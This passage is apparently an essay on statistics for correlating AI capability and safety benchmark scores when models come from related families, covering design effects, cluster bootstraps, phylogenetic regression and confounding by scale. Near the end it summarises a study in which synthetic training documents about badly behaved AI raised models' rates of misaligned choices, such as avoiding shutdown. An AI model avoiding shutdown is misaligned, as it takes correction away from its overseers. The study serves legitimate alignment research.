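The correlation between capability and safety is 0.84. To check for dependence, the analyst multiplies the residuals of each pair of models from the same family. A positive product means that both models lie on the same side of the fitted line. The products are 24, 30, 12 and 20, with an average of 21.5. The products for the other 24 pairs average −7.6. Residuals around a fitted line always sum to zero, so the products for unrelated pairs tend to be slightly negative. In these data, if one member of a family lies above the line, the other probably does too.

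The analyst can then test whether the pattern might be due to chance by assigning the models to families at random. There are 105 ways to divide eight models into four pairs, and nine of them give an average of at least 21.5, for a p-value of about 0.09. The result misses the usual threshold of 0.05 even though the two models in every family deviate in the same direction. With so few models, the test often fails to detect real dependence, so a high p-value does not justify treating relatives as independent. It is safer to assume some dependence within families from the start. How much this dependence reduces precision, and therefore how many independent models the sample is equivalent to, also depends on how similar the relatives are in capability.

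The same check can look for dependence across family lines. The analyst gives each pair of models a similarity score, such as one from PhyloLM, instead of sorting pairs into relatives and others, and tests whether more similar models have larger products of residuals. The random comparison should shuffle whole models, not single pairs. The 349 models on the Open LLM Leaderboard form 60,726 pairs, but each model appears in 348 of them, so treating the pairs as independent would be pseudoreplication. If similarity predicts the products, the analyst can include it in the main analysis, as phylogenetic regression does for related species.

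## Putting an interval on a correlation from few, related models

Ren and colleagues gave no intervals for their capabilities correlations, so readers cannot tell how much the values depend on which models were in the study. A 95% interval comes from a procedure whose intervals would contain the population's correlation in 95% of samples, if its assumptions hold. The textbook procedure assumes that the models are independent. It is the place to start, because accounting for dependence between related models usually widens the interval.

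### Independent models

A correlation cannot exceed 1, so an estimate of 0.8 has more room to be too high than too low. Fisher's transformation stretches the scale to remove this lopsidedness:

z = ½ ln[(1 + r) / (1 − r)]

The error in z is roughly normal, and its standard error depends almost entirely on the number of models. For a Pearson correlation it is 1/√(n − 3). For a Spearman correlation, statisticians usually make it slightly larger:

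standard error of z ≈ √[1.06 / (n − 3)]

The analyst adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, then converts both limits back to correlations.

The 2024 study included 26 chat models, which gives a standard error of 0.215 and a margin of 0.42. TruthfulQA's capabilities correlation among them was 0.812, or z = 1.13. The limits on z, 0.71 and 1.55, convert back to an interval of 0.61 to 0.91 for the correlation. The factor of 1.06 is less accurate for strong correlations, and replacing it with a common alternative, 1 + r²/2, gives 0.58 to 0.92. For the stereotype benchmark CrowS-Pairs, which had a correlation of 0.285, the 1.06 factor gives an interval of −0.13 to 0.61.

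TruthfulQA is clearly above 0.40, the line below which Ren and colleagues call a correlation low, but the data do not show with any confidence that CrowS-Pairs is below it. If the population's correlation were exactly 0.40, a sample of 26 independent models would still produce 0.285 or less about 27% of the time. For the whole interval to fall below 0.40, the observed correlation would have to be about zero, or the study would need about 240 independent models with the same correlation of 0.285. Showing that a benchmark is distinct from capability is therefore much harder than showing that it tracks capability closely.

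### Allowing for families

The intraclass correlation, ρ, is the share of a measure's variance that lies between families. If it is 0, relatives are no more alike than strangers, and if it is 1, all members of a family have the same score. When every family has m members, the variance of an average score is larger than it would be for independent models by a factor called the design effect:

design effect for a mean = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

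Dividing the number of models by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent models that would give the same precision. If ρ is 1, it equals the number of families.

A correlation behaves more like the slope of a line than like an average. Cameron and Miller (2015), in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference*, give an approximate design effect for a slope, which depends on how strongly both measures cluster:

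design effect for a slope ≈ 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρᵧ

The two intraclass correlations appear as a product because each model adds to the slope's error in proportion to its distance from the average capability multiplied by its departure from the trend. The variance of the summed error has one term for each model and one for each pairing of a model with a relative from its family. On average, a pairing's term is ρₓρᵧ times as large as a single model's term, and every model has m − 1 relatives. If the members of a family differ widely in capability, ρₓ is small, and a departure they share mostly moves the line up or down without tilting it.

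Strictly, ρᵧ should describe the departures from the trend, not the safety scores. Both give the same ρᵧ when capability and safety are unrelated, but they can give quite different values when the relation is strong.

Suppose the 26 chat models came from eight families of equal size, so m averages 3.25, and that ρₓ is 0.8 and ρᵧ is 0.6. These values are illustrative, not estimates from the study. The design effect is then 1 + 2.25 × 0.48 = 2.08, and the effective sample size is 12.5. Putting 12.5 into Fisher's formula in place of 26 widens the interval for TruthfulQA to between 0.44 and 0.95.

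| Assumption about the 26 models | Effective sample size | Interval around 0.812 | Interval around 0.285 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 26 | 0.61 to 0.91 | −0.13 to 0.61 |
| Eight equal families, ρₓ = 0.4 and ρᵧ = 0.3 | 20.5 | 0.57 to 0.92 | −0.19 to 0.65 |
| Eight equal families, ρₓ = 0.8 and ρᵧ = 0.6 | 12.5 | 0.44 to 0.95 | −0.35 to 0.74 |
| Eight unequal families, ρₓ = 0.8 and ρᵧ = 0.6 | 7.9 | 0.22 to 0.97 | −0.55 to 0.83 |

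The families in the last row have 10, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1 members. For unequal families, the formula replaces m − 1 with

m̄ − 1 + V/m̄

where m̄ is the average family size and V is the variance of the sizes. Here this raises 2.25 to 4.77, because a typical model now has more relatives in the sample. The effective sample size drops below the number of families, since the family of ten dominates the result.

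All these intervals are approximate because they come from applying a formula for a slope to a rank correlation and treating the intraclass correlations as known. The effective sample size also depends on the quantity being estimated. With the same eight equal families, the 26 models have an effective sample size of 12.5 for the slope, 11.1 for the average safety score, and 9.3 for the average capability score.

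Even a weak resemblance within families matters when the families are large. Cameron and Miller describe an analysis of the earnings of 18,946 people in 49 groups defined by US state. The errors within a state correlated at only 0.032, but the measure of interest was the same for everyone in a state, so ρₓ was 1. With 387 people per state on average, the design effect was 13.3, so the correct standard errors were 3.7 times the usual ones. A leaderboard with hundreds of uploads per base model could have the same problem.

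### Estimating uncertainty from the families themselves

An analyst who prefers not to assume values for the intraclass correlations can let the data show how much families vary.

| Method | Procedure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Family bootstrap | Draw whole families with replacement and recompute the correlation, thousands of times | An interval |
| Cluster-robust standard error | Add up the errors within each family before squaring them | A standard error for the slope |
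| Family-level permutation | Shuffle the safety scores between families as intact blocks | A p-value |
| Leaving one family out | Recompute the correlation without each family in turn | A range, or a standard error after rescaling |

All of these methods rely on the differences between families, so adding models from the same families does little to make the methods more reliable. The eight invented models from the previous section (K1 to N2, in four families of two) show what can go wrong. Their correlation was 0.84 and the slope of the line was 0.50.

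To compute a cluster-robust standard error, the analyst multiplies each model's distance from the average capability by its residual, then adds the products within each family. The family totals are −170, 45, 0 and 125. The square root of the sum of their squares is about 216. Dividing this by the sum of squared distances in capability, 1,800, gives a standard error of 0.120. The ordinary formula, which ignores families, gives 0.134. The correction meant to account for dependence has made the result look more precise, even though both members of every family lie on the same side of the fitted line.

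This happens because the line is fitted to the same data, which makes the residuals smaller than the true errors, and because four totals are too few for a good average. Cameron and Miller recommend at least two adjustments. Multiplying the variance by G/(G − 1), where G is the number of families, raises the standard error to 0.138. Using a t distribution with G − 1 degrees of freedom replaces the multiplier of 1.96 with 3.18. The interval for the slope is then 0.06 to 0.94.

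Leaving out families K, L, M and N in turn changes the correlation from 0.84 to 0.93, 0.86, 0.86 and 0.70. Family N has the most influence, but the range of these values is not a confidence interval, because any two of the reduced samples share half of the original families. The jackknife rescales the changes in the slope to get a standard error, which is 0.24 here. According to Cameron and Miller, the jackknife overstates the variance if the errors are independent with equal variance, whereas the standard cluster-robust formula usually understates it. With four families, the analyst has little basis for choosing between 0.14 and 0.24.

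With four families, the family bootstrap can draw only 35 different samples, and about a third of its draws contain at most two families. Eight families allow 6,435 different samples, but a given family is still missing from about a third of the draws. If that family is unusual, the bootstrapped correlations can form two separate clumps. Cameron and Miller advise plotting the bootstrapped correlations before trusting any interval.

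A permutation test can rearrange four families' blocks of safety scores in only 24 ways, so its p-value cannot be lower than 1/24, or about 0.04. In the example, three of these arrangements give a correlation at least as high as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.125. The ordinary one-sided test, which treats the eight models as independent, gives about 0.005. The results differ partly because the permutation test keeps each family's stronger model paired with a stronger model's safety score, so it only tests whether more capable families are safer. It also requires families of equal size that are interchangeable if that claim is false.

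Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2006), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, simulated data with a known slope to see how often each method wrongly rejected it. A correct test would reject the true slope 5% of the time. Each group had 30 members, and half the variance of both the predictor and the errors lay between groups.

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups | 30 groups |
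|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the groups | 42.6% | 47.9% | 49.0% | 47.2% |
| Cluster-robust standard error | 19.5% | 13.2% | 9.3% | 6.9% |
| Standard error from a group bootstrap | 15.2% | 12.2% | 9.6% | 7.2% |
| Jackknife | 8.8% | 8.4% | 7.2% | 5.7% |
| Wild cluster bootstrap | 5.4% | 6.2% | 4.5% | 4.5% |

The wild cluster bootstrap did best. It fits the data under the hypothesis being tested, flips the signs of all the residuals in randomly chosen groups, and compares the real test statistic with those from the altered datasets. To get an interval, the analyst repeats the test for many possible slopes and keeps the ones the test does not reject. Having few families limits this method too. With five families, the sign flips produce only 16 distinct results, so even the most extreme outcome shows only that the p-value is below 1/16. A version with six possible weights per family reduces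 this problem, and Cameron and Miller report that it is the better choice with fewer than ten groups.

For a cross-model study with eight to twenty families, the wild cluster bootstrap is a reasonable main analysis, reported alongside the correlations obtained by leaving out one family at a time. With three or four families, it is more honest to report the correlation only as a description of the models tested.

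### A claim about panels of 11 to 20 models

Some AI researchers already cite this literature. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested twenty models on cultural values, eleven of them also in Russian. They warn that ranking models requires treating each model as a cluster, and that with 11 to 20 models, tests at the 5% level have false-positive rates of 8% to 12%. They attribute a standard minimum of about 50 clusters to Cameron and Miller.

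The percentages are plausible for one kind of test. Cameron and Miller report simulations in which the cluster-robust test had false-positive rates of 11.8% with ten clusters and 8.1% with twenty. In simulations with a different design, the rates were 8.0% and 5.8%. But the minimum of 50 is a misreading. Cameron and Miller say that 50 clusters appear to be enough for one common type of data on US states, but that no number clearly separates "few" from "enough". In a 2022 presentation, *Cluster-Robust Inference*, they add that the problem can occur even with many clusters, for example when the clusters differ in size. In one simulation with ten clusters, the rate rose from about 12% to 18% when half the clusters were five times as large as the others.

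More importantly, these rates apply only to the cluster-robust test with a multiplier of 1.96, not to small panels in general. For twenty independent models with normally distributed scores, the ordinary test of a Pearson correlation has a false-positive rate of 5%. The quoted rates also do not apply to Didenko and colleagues' main analysis, which measures how well model rankings agree across conditions and compares the result with random shuffles.

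Treating every model as its own cluster also assumes that no two models are related, and the error rate could exceed 12% if they are. Cameron, Gelbach and Miller applied a test that ignored grouping to data with ten groups, and varied the group size. The false-positive rate was 10.6% with two members per group (twenty observations in all) and 26.8% with ten. The design effect formula for a slope predicts about 8% and 28%, which is fairly close even though the formula ignores the extra error from having few groups.

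### Uncertainty about questions and uncertainty about models

*OMNIVCBENCH* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents a biology benchmark of 6,077 questions about figures from 1,080 scientific papers. Eleven models answered the questions both by choosing from six options and by writing a free response, which another model scored. The Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.964, and Li and colleagues calculated two different intervals for it.

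| What the bootstrap redraws | What it keeps fixed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The papers behind the questions | The eleven models | 0.927 to 0.973 |
| The models | The questions | 0.767 to 1.000 |

The first interval shows how the correlation might change if the same eleven models answered questions from other papers. It is computed from the 5,654 questions with usable results for every model. Whole papers are redrawn because questions about the same paper are related, just as models in a family are. The second interval shows how the correlation might change with other models and is about five times as wide. Li and colleagues warn that redrawing papers "does not increase the number of independent model points", which stays at eleven. Doubling the number of papers would narrow the first interval but hardly affect the second.

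Even the wider interval may be too narrow, because the model bootstrap treats the eleven models as independent. Two of them are Qwen3-VL-8B and a version of it that the researchers fine-tuned, and these score almost the same on multiple choice (33.8% and 34.3%) and on free responses (2.33 and 2.38 out of 5).

Li and colleagues also left out each of seven families in turn, and the Spearman correlation stayed between 0.917 and 0.967. This is reassuring about the influence of any single family, but removing one family never removes the main feature of the data, which is that the four proprietary models all score far above the seven open ones in both formats. Among the proprietary models alone, the Pearson correlation was only 0.208. With four models, Fisher's interval around that value runs from −0.94 to 0.97, so we can't tell from these data whether the two formats agree within that group.

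A claim about other models and other questions needs an interval that reflects the uncertainty from sampling both. The analyst can resample both models (or whole families) and questions in each bootstrap round. Few safety studies need this added complexity if the interval from resampling only questions is much narrower than the interval from resampling only models, because the models then account for nearly all the uncertainty.

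### Correcting for noisy scores

Noise in the scores pulls a correlation towards zero, an effect called attenuation. Turning round the earlier formula for it gives an estimate of the correlation without the noise:

corrected correlation ≈ observed correlation / √(Rₓ × Rᵧ)

where Rₓ and Rᵧ are the reliabilities of the two scores. Suppose the capabilities score has a reliability of 0.95 and CrowS-Pairs one of 0.70, both invented figures. The correction divides by 0.82 and raises the correlation of 0.285 to 0.35. It stretches the interval for independent models by the same factor, to between −0.16 and 0.75. The correction removes an expected bias but adds no information about the models, and uncertainty about the reliabilities would widen the interval further.

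In a test for safetywashing, attenuation favours the benchmark's designer, because an unreliable benchmark can appear more distinct from capability than it is. A benchmark whose true correlation with capability is 0.50 would have an observed correlation of only 0.285 if its reliability were about 0.32 and the capabilities score had no noise. A designer who reports a low capabilities correlation should also report the benchmark's reliability on the same models, because reliability falls when models are more alike.

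The correction assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. If both scores use the same questions or the same judge, shared errors can make the observed correlation too high, and dividing by the reliabilities would inflate it further. In Li and colleagues' study, both formats used the same questions, and the judge that scored the free responses also helped select the wrong options for the multiple-choice version. Li and colleagues therefore describe the correlation between formats as a measure of internal consistency.

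### Many correlations from one set of models

A study that correlates dozens of safety benchmarks with capability uses the same models and the same capability scores every time. If the sample happens to include a capable model with unusually thorough safety training, that model raises many of the correlations at once. When two safety benchmarks are both unrelated to capability in the population, the errors in their correlations with capability are correlated about as strongly as the benchmarks' scores are with each other.

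Suppose a researcher tests 20 safety benchmarks that are all unrelated to capability but correlate with one another at 0.6. At the 5% level, the researcher will get one false positive on average. The correlation among the benchmarks does not change this average, but it makes false positives more likely to occur together.

| False positives among 20 benchmarks | If the errors were independent | If the errors correlate at 0.6 |
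|---|---|---|
| None | 36% of studies | about 65% of studies |
| Five or more | 0.3% of studies | about 6% of studies |

When correlations share errors, one unlucky choice of models could make five of them significant at once. Standard corrections for multiple testing, such as Holm's, still limit the chance of any false positive if each p-value is valid, but they don't fix p-values calculated without accounting for model families.

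Ren and colleagues found that about half of their safety benchmarks correlate highly with capability. That share is therefore less certain than the number of benchmarks suggests. An analyst could put an interval on it by resampling whole model families and recording how many correlations exceed the chosen threshold in each draw. Each draw would require recomputing both the correlations and the capabilities score, since the score depends on which models are included. Similar results among the 27 base models are only partly independent support if the chat models were post-trained from some of those base models.

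Shared errors can also make comparisons between benchmarks more precise. If an unusual set of models raises two correlations by similar amounts, the difference between them changes little. The correlations for TruthfulQA and CrowS-Pairs differ by 0.84 on Fisher's scale. With 26 independent models, the standard error of that difference would be about 0.30 if the two errors were unrelated, and smaller if they were positively correlated. The 2024 data can therefore support the claim that TruthfulQA tracks capability more closely than CrowS-Pairs does, but not the claim that the CrowS-Pairs correlation is below 0.40. With an effective sample of 12.5 and unrelated errors, the standard error would be 0.47, and the comparison between the two benchmarks would be uncertain too.

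## Separating the effects of family and scale

Resampling whole families gives a more realistic interval around a pooled correlation, but the correlation may still combine two opposite relations. The following invented study has four families with three models each. Each cell gives a capability score, then a safety score.

| Family | Small model | Medium model | Large model | Family average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
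| Ash | 1, 35 | 2, 30 | 3, 25 | 2, 30 |
| Birch | 3, 55 | 4, 50 | 5, 45 | 4, 50 |
| Cedar | 5, 75 | 6, 70 | 7, 65 | 6, 70 |
| Elm | 7, 95 | 8, 90 | 9, 85 | 8, 90 |

The family averages rise together, but inside every family the more capable models are less safe.

| Correlation | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled, all twelve models | 0.86 | Do the more capable models on this list tend to be safer? |
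| Between families, four averages | +1 | Do families with more capable models have safer ones? |
| Within families, after subtracting the averages | −1 | Is a more capable model safer than its siblings? |

In the formula for the pooled correlation, each model's distance from the average capability is multiplied by its distance from the average safety score, and these products sum to 560. Differences between families contribute 600 and differences within families contribute −40, so the negative relation within families hardly affects the result. The pooled line rises by 8.2 safety points per unit of capability, but this rate doesn't match any actual choice between these models. Moving to the next family up gains 10 points per unit on average, while moving to a larger model in the same family loses 5 points per unit.

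### Removing copies, averaging and family offsets

The simplest remedy is to delete near-duplicates. Ilić and Gignac (2024) did this for the factor analysis mentioned earlier, cutting 3,862 leaderboard entries to 591. According to Kearns, they combined clustering algorithms with subjective criteria. Deleting copies stops one popular model from filling the table, but it leaves siblings with clearly different scores, probably including all twelve models above. Clustering by benchmark scores may also remove unrelated models that happen to score alike, so lineage records, where they exist, are a safer basis for deciding what to delete.

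Drawing a random subset of models does not remove the dependence among related ones. In *Phylogenies and the Comparative Method* (1985), the biologist Joseph Felsenstein imagined two species that each give rise to 100 nearly identical daughter species. A biologist who draws 50 of the 200 at random still has only two independent data points, and will probably find a "significant" correlation between brain and body weight. Using rank correlation does little to solve the problem. In simulated data on 40 species from two groups of close relatives, an ordinary regression was significant (p < 0.05) and a Spearman correlation was nearly significant (p < 0.065), although neither group showed a significant relation on its own. Felsenstein put the number of independent points nearer to 3 than to 40.

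Averaging by family leaves one row per family and targets the between-family correlation. It is easy to explain, but the sample becomes very small. With four independent families, even an observed correlation of 0.90 has a p-value of 0.10. The averages also retain some of the within-family relation:

covariance of averages = covariance of true family levels + (within-family covariance / m)

where m is the number of models per family. If most families have only one or two models, the second term can be large.

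Family fixed effects do the reverse, giving each family its own starting level and estimating one common slope within families:

safetyᵢⱼ = aⱼ + b × capabilityᵢⱼ + errorᵢⱼ

Here i is the model and j is its family. Subtracting each family's averages first gives the same b, which is −5 in the example. The level aⱼ absorbs everything that affects all members of a family equally, including unmeasured influences such as a developer's internal safety policy. Fixed effects therefore cannot show whether developers with stricter policies produce safer models.

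A family with only one model contributes nothing to b. The previous section considered 26 models in families of 10, 5, 3, 3, 2, 1, 1 and 1. Subtracting the family averages leaves only 18 independent differences, nine of them from the largest family. The estimate would mostly describe how one developer's models differ from one another.

All of these remedies except removing copies depend on how the analyst groups models into families. Cross-national researchers have the same difficulty grouping countries into regions. *Ecological Threats and Cultural Systems*, a study of whether epidemics and disasters predict collectivism, notes that researchers have no consensus on how to group countries, and that using categories instead of degrees of closeness can produce both false positives and missed effects.

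### Estimating both correlations at once

A multilevel model divides each model's pair of scores into parts:

scores = overall average + family part + model's own part

The family part and the model's own part each contain one number for capability and one for safety. The correlation between these numbers is the between-family correlation in the family part and the within-family correlation in the model's own part, and the analyst gets an estimate and an interval for each.

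Linguists use such models because related languages inherit features from a common ancestor. Jäger (2026), in *Computational Typology*, used one to test whether languages that put grammatical markers at the front of words also put prepositions before nouns, instead of postpositions after them, and whether languages with more speakers have more speech sounds. The brackets contain 95% credible intervals, the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals.

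| Features | Languages | Ignoring families | Between families | Within families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefixes and prepositions | 422 | 0.79 (0.57 to 0.99) | 0.706 (0.491 to 0.859) | 0.504 (−0.671 to 0.983) |
| Speakers and speech sounds | 1,182 | 0.39 (0.341 to 0.437) | 0.583 (0.407 to 0.731) | −0.068 (−0.129 to −0.006) |

For prefixes and prepositions, 422 languages were too few to show even whether the within-family correlation is positive or negative. The features are coarse categories that vary much more between families than within them. Safety researchers with 26 models should expect a similarly wide confidence interval if models from the same family score alike. Reporting only the correlation of 0.504 would falsely suggest that the relation holds within families.

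The result for speakers and speech sounds is a milder version of the four-family example, with the pooled correlation coming almost entirely from differences between families. Jäger essentially rules out a direct causal link and concludes that a third factor, probably connected to geography, explains the family-level correlation. The same reasoning would be riskier for AI models, because a near-zero correlation within families could also arise if capability made models safer while something else that grows with size made them less safe.

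### Phylogenetic regression

A multilevel model with family categories treats all members of a family as equally close. In Jäger's example, Spanish counts as no closer to Portuguese than to Greek. Similarly, two lightly fine-tuned versions of one AI model would count as no closer to each other than to a much larger model in the same family that the developer trained separately.

Phylogenetic regression replaces the categories with a family tree. Felsenstein assumed that traits drift randomly along each branch and that the variance of the drift is proportional to the branch's length. Two species share all the drift that happened before their lineages split and none that happened afterwards, so

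expected covariance = rate of drift × length of shared ancestry

An analyst can use a phylogenetic tree to convert data on related species into independent comparisons. The difference between two siblings depends only on what happened after they split, so it is independent of the difference between siblings elsewhere in the tree. The analyst divides that difference by the standard deviation that the branch lengths imply, replaces the pair with an estimate of its ancestor, and repeats the process down to the root. Eight species give seven comparisons for each trait, and the correlation between two traits' comparisons is their phylogenetic correlation. Garland and Ives (2000) showed in *Using the Past to Predict the Present* that this procedure is functionally identical to generalised least squares, a form of regression in which the analyst specifies the expected covariances directly.

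Branch lengths matter a lot. Suppose the four invented families split from a common starting point, and the three models in each family split from each other later.

| Share of a model's history in common with its siblings | Phylogenetic correlation |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.86 |
| 50% | 0.56 |
| 80% | 0.07 |
| 90% | −0.29 |
| 99% | −0.89 |

If the models share no history, the method gives the ordinary pooled correlation. As siblings share more history, the method gives more weight to differences between them relative to differences between families, and the result moves towards the within-family correlation. The method assumes that the correlation is the same throughout the tree. That assumption is false in this example, so the result blends the within-family and between-family correlations, with weights set by the branch lengths.

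Jäger avoided this problem by combining the tree with a separate family-level correlation. For prefixes and prepositions, the correlation between changes along the branches was 0.349, with an interval from 0.065 to 0.622. The added information about relatedness made the sign clear, which family categories had not done. For speakers and speech sounds, the correlation was −0.041, and the interval included zero. The tree came from comparing word lists and gets some history wrong, such as placing Greek next to the Germanic languages, so it is an approximate guide to which languages should resemble one another.

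### Tests on simulated nations

Claessens, Kyritsis and Atkinson (2023), in *Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*, tested several remedies on simulated data for 236 nations. They generated two causally unrelated traits and made each one similar either among neighbouring nations or among nations with shared cultural ancestry. A sound method would report a relation about 5% of the time. The table gives their results for the strongest dependence, which accounted for 80% of the variation in each trait.

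| Method | False positives, spatial dependence | False positives, shared ancestry |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 77% | 36% |
| Continent fixed effects | 35% | Little change |
| Language-family fixed effects | Above 50% | 32% |
| Covariance based on geographic distance | 23% | Still produced false positives |
| Covariance based on linguistic relatedness | Still produced false positives | Eliminated |

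Fixed effects for language families barely improved on making no correction, because nations within a family were still related to different degrees. A covariance matrix worked much better, but only if it described the kind of closeness between nations that had shaped the data. Using both matrices worked about as well as using only the relevant one, so including an unnecessary matrix did little harm in a sample of this size.

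Claessens and colleagues also reanalysed twelve published correlations between nations. After they controlled for geography and ancestry, the intervals for six of them included zero. They don't claim to have refuted those six studies, because they mostly reanalysed simple correlations and left out the other variables used in the original papers.

### Why AI models do not form a tree

These methods only partly apply to AI models, because merged models have several parents and developers often do not disclose a model's lineage. Distillation, or training on another model's outputs, also passes behaviour between models with no common base, much as neighbouring languages borrow words. Jäger acknowledges that phylogenetic control does not account for such contact between languages.

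Generalised least squares needs a covariance matrix but not a tree, so some of these problems are manageable. An analyst could give a merged model the average of its parents' expected covariances with every other model, although averaging parameters does not guarantee average behaviour. Where relations between models are undisclosed, an analyst can estimate them from the similarity of the models' outputs. Those outputs should be text unrelated to the safety benchmark, because adjusting for similarity in the safety answers would remove part of the relation under study. Estimating how strongly each kind of closeness matters would still be difficult with 26 models.

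Branch lengths have no obvious unit either. Post-training takes far less computation than pretraining but can change refusals much more, so a tree scaled by compute would be misleading for many safety measures. Felsenstein allowed one exception, that ancestry can be ignored if traits respond almost immediately to current conditions. If a developer's latest post-training almost completely determines how a model refuses requests, models that share a base but come from different developers might be nearly independent on that measure. He asked anyone who relies on this exception to say so, and an analyst can test whether it applies by repeating the earlier check on residuals with the models grouped by base.

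### Scale and release date as common causes

Like model family, scale and release date can produce misleading correlations. Scale can do so if developers spend more on safety training for their largest models. The LessWrong commenter shash42 raised release date as an objection to the 2024 capabilities correlations. If capability and safety each correlated at 0.7 with release date and had no other connection, they would correlate at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 with each other.

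The usual adjustment is a partial correlation, which removes the part of each score that a straight line on a third variable z predicts:

r_adjusted = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √[(1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²)]

In this case, adjusting for release date would correctly reduce the correlation to zero. But date is only a stand-in for practices that change over time, so a direct record of which safety training each model received would be better. Release date can also depend on safety if a developer delays a model that fails its safety tests.

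Adjusting for scale is harder because scale and capability are nearly the same thing inside a family. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 base models from 21 families. Their first principal component, which explained nearly 80% of the variation in benchmark scores, followed

capability ≈ θ_f × log(training compute) + ν_f

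where the slope θ_f and the starting level ν_f differ between families. Within families that had consistent training recipes, log compute explained more than 90% of the variance in this component. An analyst who adjusts for both family and compute therefore has less than a tenth of the within-family variation in capability left. With the same scatter in safety scores, the standard error of the capability slope would be more than three times as large, and restoring the lost precision would require over ten times as many models.

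Compute is a poor common scale for comparing model families because some developers get more capability from the same amount. A single adjustment for log compute across all models doesn't remove these differences in capability. The differences are useful for studying capability separately from scale, but they may reflect better data or more skilled staff, which could also affect safety.

### Models that include scale or family

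Ruan and colleagues assume that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into capability, and that performance on other tasks depends on capability alone. These assumptions worked well for the capabilities they tested. They fitted curves to 47 models trained with no more compute than Llama 2 7B and predicted the results of 30 models above that limit. On tasks such as unscrambling words, predictions from the principal components were much more accurate than predictions from compute. They also published their formulas in advance and checked them on 20 later models, including Llama 3.1 405B.

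The assumption is less plausible for safety, because developers can train equally capable models to behave differently. In the invented study, Ash's large model and Birch's small model both have a capability of 3, but their safety scores are 25 and 55. No function of capability alone can predict both. Before applying this approach to a safety benchmark, an analyst should check whether similarly capable models from different families have similar safety scores.

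Kearns argues that principal components have another weakness, since they treat all the variation in scores as capability, including quirks of individual tests. Plain factor analysis allows for such quirks but ignores model size:

scores = loadings × capabilities + test-specific error

The "structured capabilities model" that Kearns proposes keeps this equation and adds another:

capabilities = weights × log(number of parameters) + remainder

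Before fitting the model, Kearns transforms the scores to allow for random guessing and for the S-shaped rise in accuracy with size. Both models compared below use these transformed scores and five capabilities.

| Measure of fit | Better if | Plain factor analysis | Structured model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative fit index | Higher | 0.984 | 0.978 |
| Root mean square error of approximation | Lower | 0.062 | 0.068 |
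| Akaike information criterion | Lower | 222,038 | 218,743 |
| Bayesian information criterion | Lower | 222,703 | 219,439 |

Plain factor analysis reproduces the observed scores slightly better, but the structured model does better on the two information criteria, which weigh fit against the number of estimated parameters. This supports including size, but it is unsurprising because size predicts performance and only the structured model uses it. The criteria also treat all 4,395 AI models as independent, although many are related.

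Kearns credits the structured model with removing a dominant factor that mostly stood for size. Plain factor analysis of the untransformed scores produced one factor with 72% of the explained variance. But plain factor analysis of the transformed scores produces three large factors with 41%, 37% and 14%, almost the same as the structured model's 41%, 36% and 14%. The transformation therefore seems to have removed the dominant factor, and the size term made little difference. All three large factors in the structured model still correlate with size, as they should if size affects capability, so an analyst cannot treat them as measures of capability independent of size.

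Kearns withheld each of 19 reasoning tasks in turn, estimated capabilities from the others, and predicted the top fifth of the withheld task's scores from its lower scores. The average squared error was 1.156 for the structured model, 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues, and 3.561 for size alone. The structured model had a lower error than Ruan and colleagues' method on 12 tasks, but one task accounts for about 70% of its average advantage. Without that task, the average errors are 0.89 for the structured model and 0.99 for the other method. Kearns reports a p-value of 0.637 for the difference between the two methods. A paired test on the same published errors, which compares the methods task by task, gives about 0.18. Neither test establishes that the structured model predicts better.

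None of these tasks measures safety, and Kearns makes no causal claim. The structured model also has no term for family, so adding size to it does not separate a developer's influence from the effect of scale.

### When adjustment removes the effect under study

Whether to adjust for a variable depends on its causal role, which the correlations alone may not reveal. The next table compares two hypothetical cases. In the first, scale raises capability, and capability makes models safer. In the second, scale raises capability and separately makes models safer, for example because developers put more safety work into larger models.

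| Correlation | Capability changes safety | Scale affects both separately |
|---|---|---|
| Scale and capability | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Capability and safety | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Scale and safety | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Capability and safety, adjusted for scale | 0.24 | 0 |
| Scale and safety, adjusted for capability | 0 | 0.24 |

A researcher who asks whether building larger models changes their safety should not adjust for capability. If scale affects safety only through capability, that adjustment reduces a real effect to zero. A researcher who asks whether capability itself changes safety should adjust for scale, because scale may affect both capability and safety.

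Even the correct adjustment can make an effect look weaker than it is. In the first world, a rise of one standard deviation in capability raises safety by 0.50 standard deviations, and a regression that includes scale still gives a slope of 0.50 on average. The partial correlation falls to 0.24 only because most of the variation in capability was shared with scale. Reporting the slope and its interval helps readers avoid mistaking this loss of information for a weak effect.

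With 26 independent models, the interval around a partial correlation of 0.24 runs from −0.17 to 0.58, which is too wide to distinguish the two worlds. A study would need about 130 independent models to have an 80% chance of detecting the first world's adjusted correlation at the 5% level.

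## Study designs that need no sample of the model population

Few safety researchers could assemble the 130 independent models needed in the last calculation. They can instead train a few models themselves, compare each model with itself under different conditions, describe a small group of models in detail, or predict how models that do not exist yet will behave. None of these designs treats the models as a random sample, and each supports a different kind of claim.

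### Controlled sets of models

If several models differ in only one factor, such as size, data, random seed or safety training, a researcher can attribute differences in their behaviour to that factor. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard et al., 2026) used this design to test whether text about AI in the training data affects a model's behaviour. The team compared four 6.9-billion-parameter models, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. They trained the baseline on ordinary data and filtered most discussion of AI out of the second model's data. The other two models used the baseline's data plus about 1% synthetic documents. One model's documents showed AI systems behaving badly, and the other's showed them behaving well.

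The test had 4,174 questions, each offering an aligned and a misaligned action, such as accepting or avoiding a shutdown. The synthetic documents covered scenarios from the 2,671 questions based on articles, but none from the 1,503 based on textbooks.

| Training data | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 45% | 40% |
| AI discussion filtered out | 31% | 22% |
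| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
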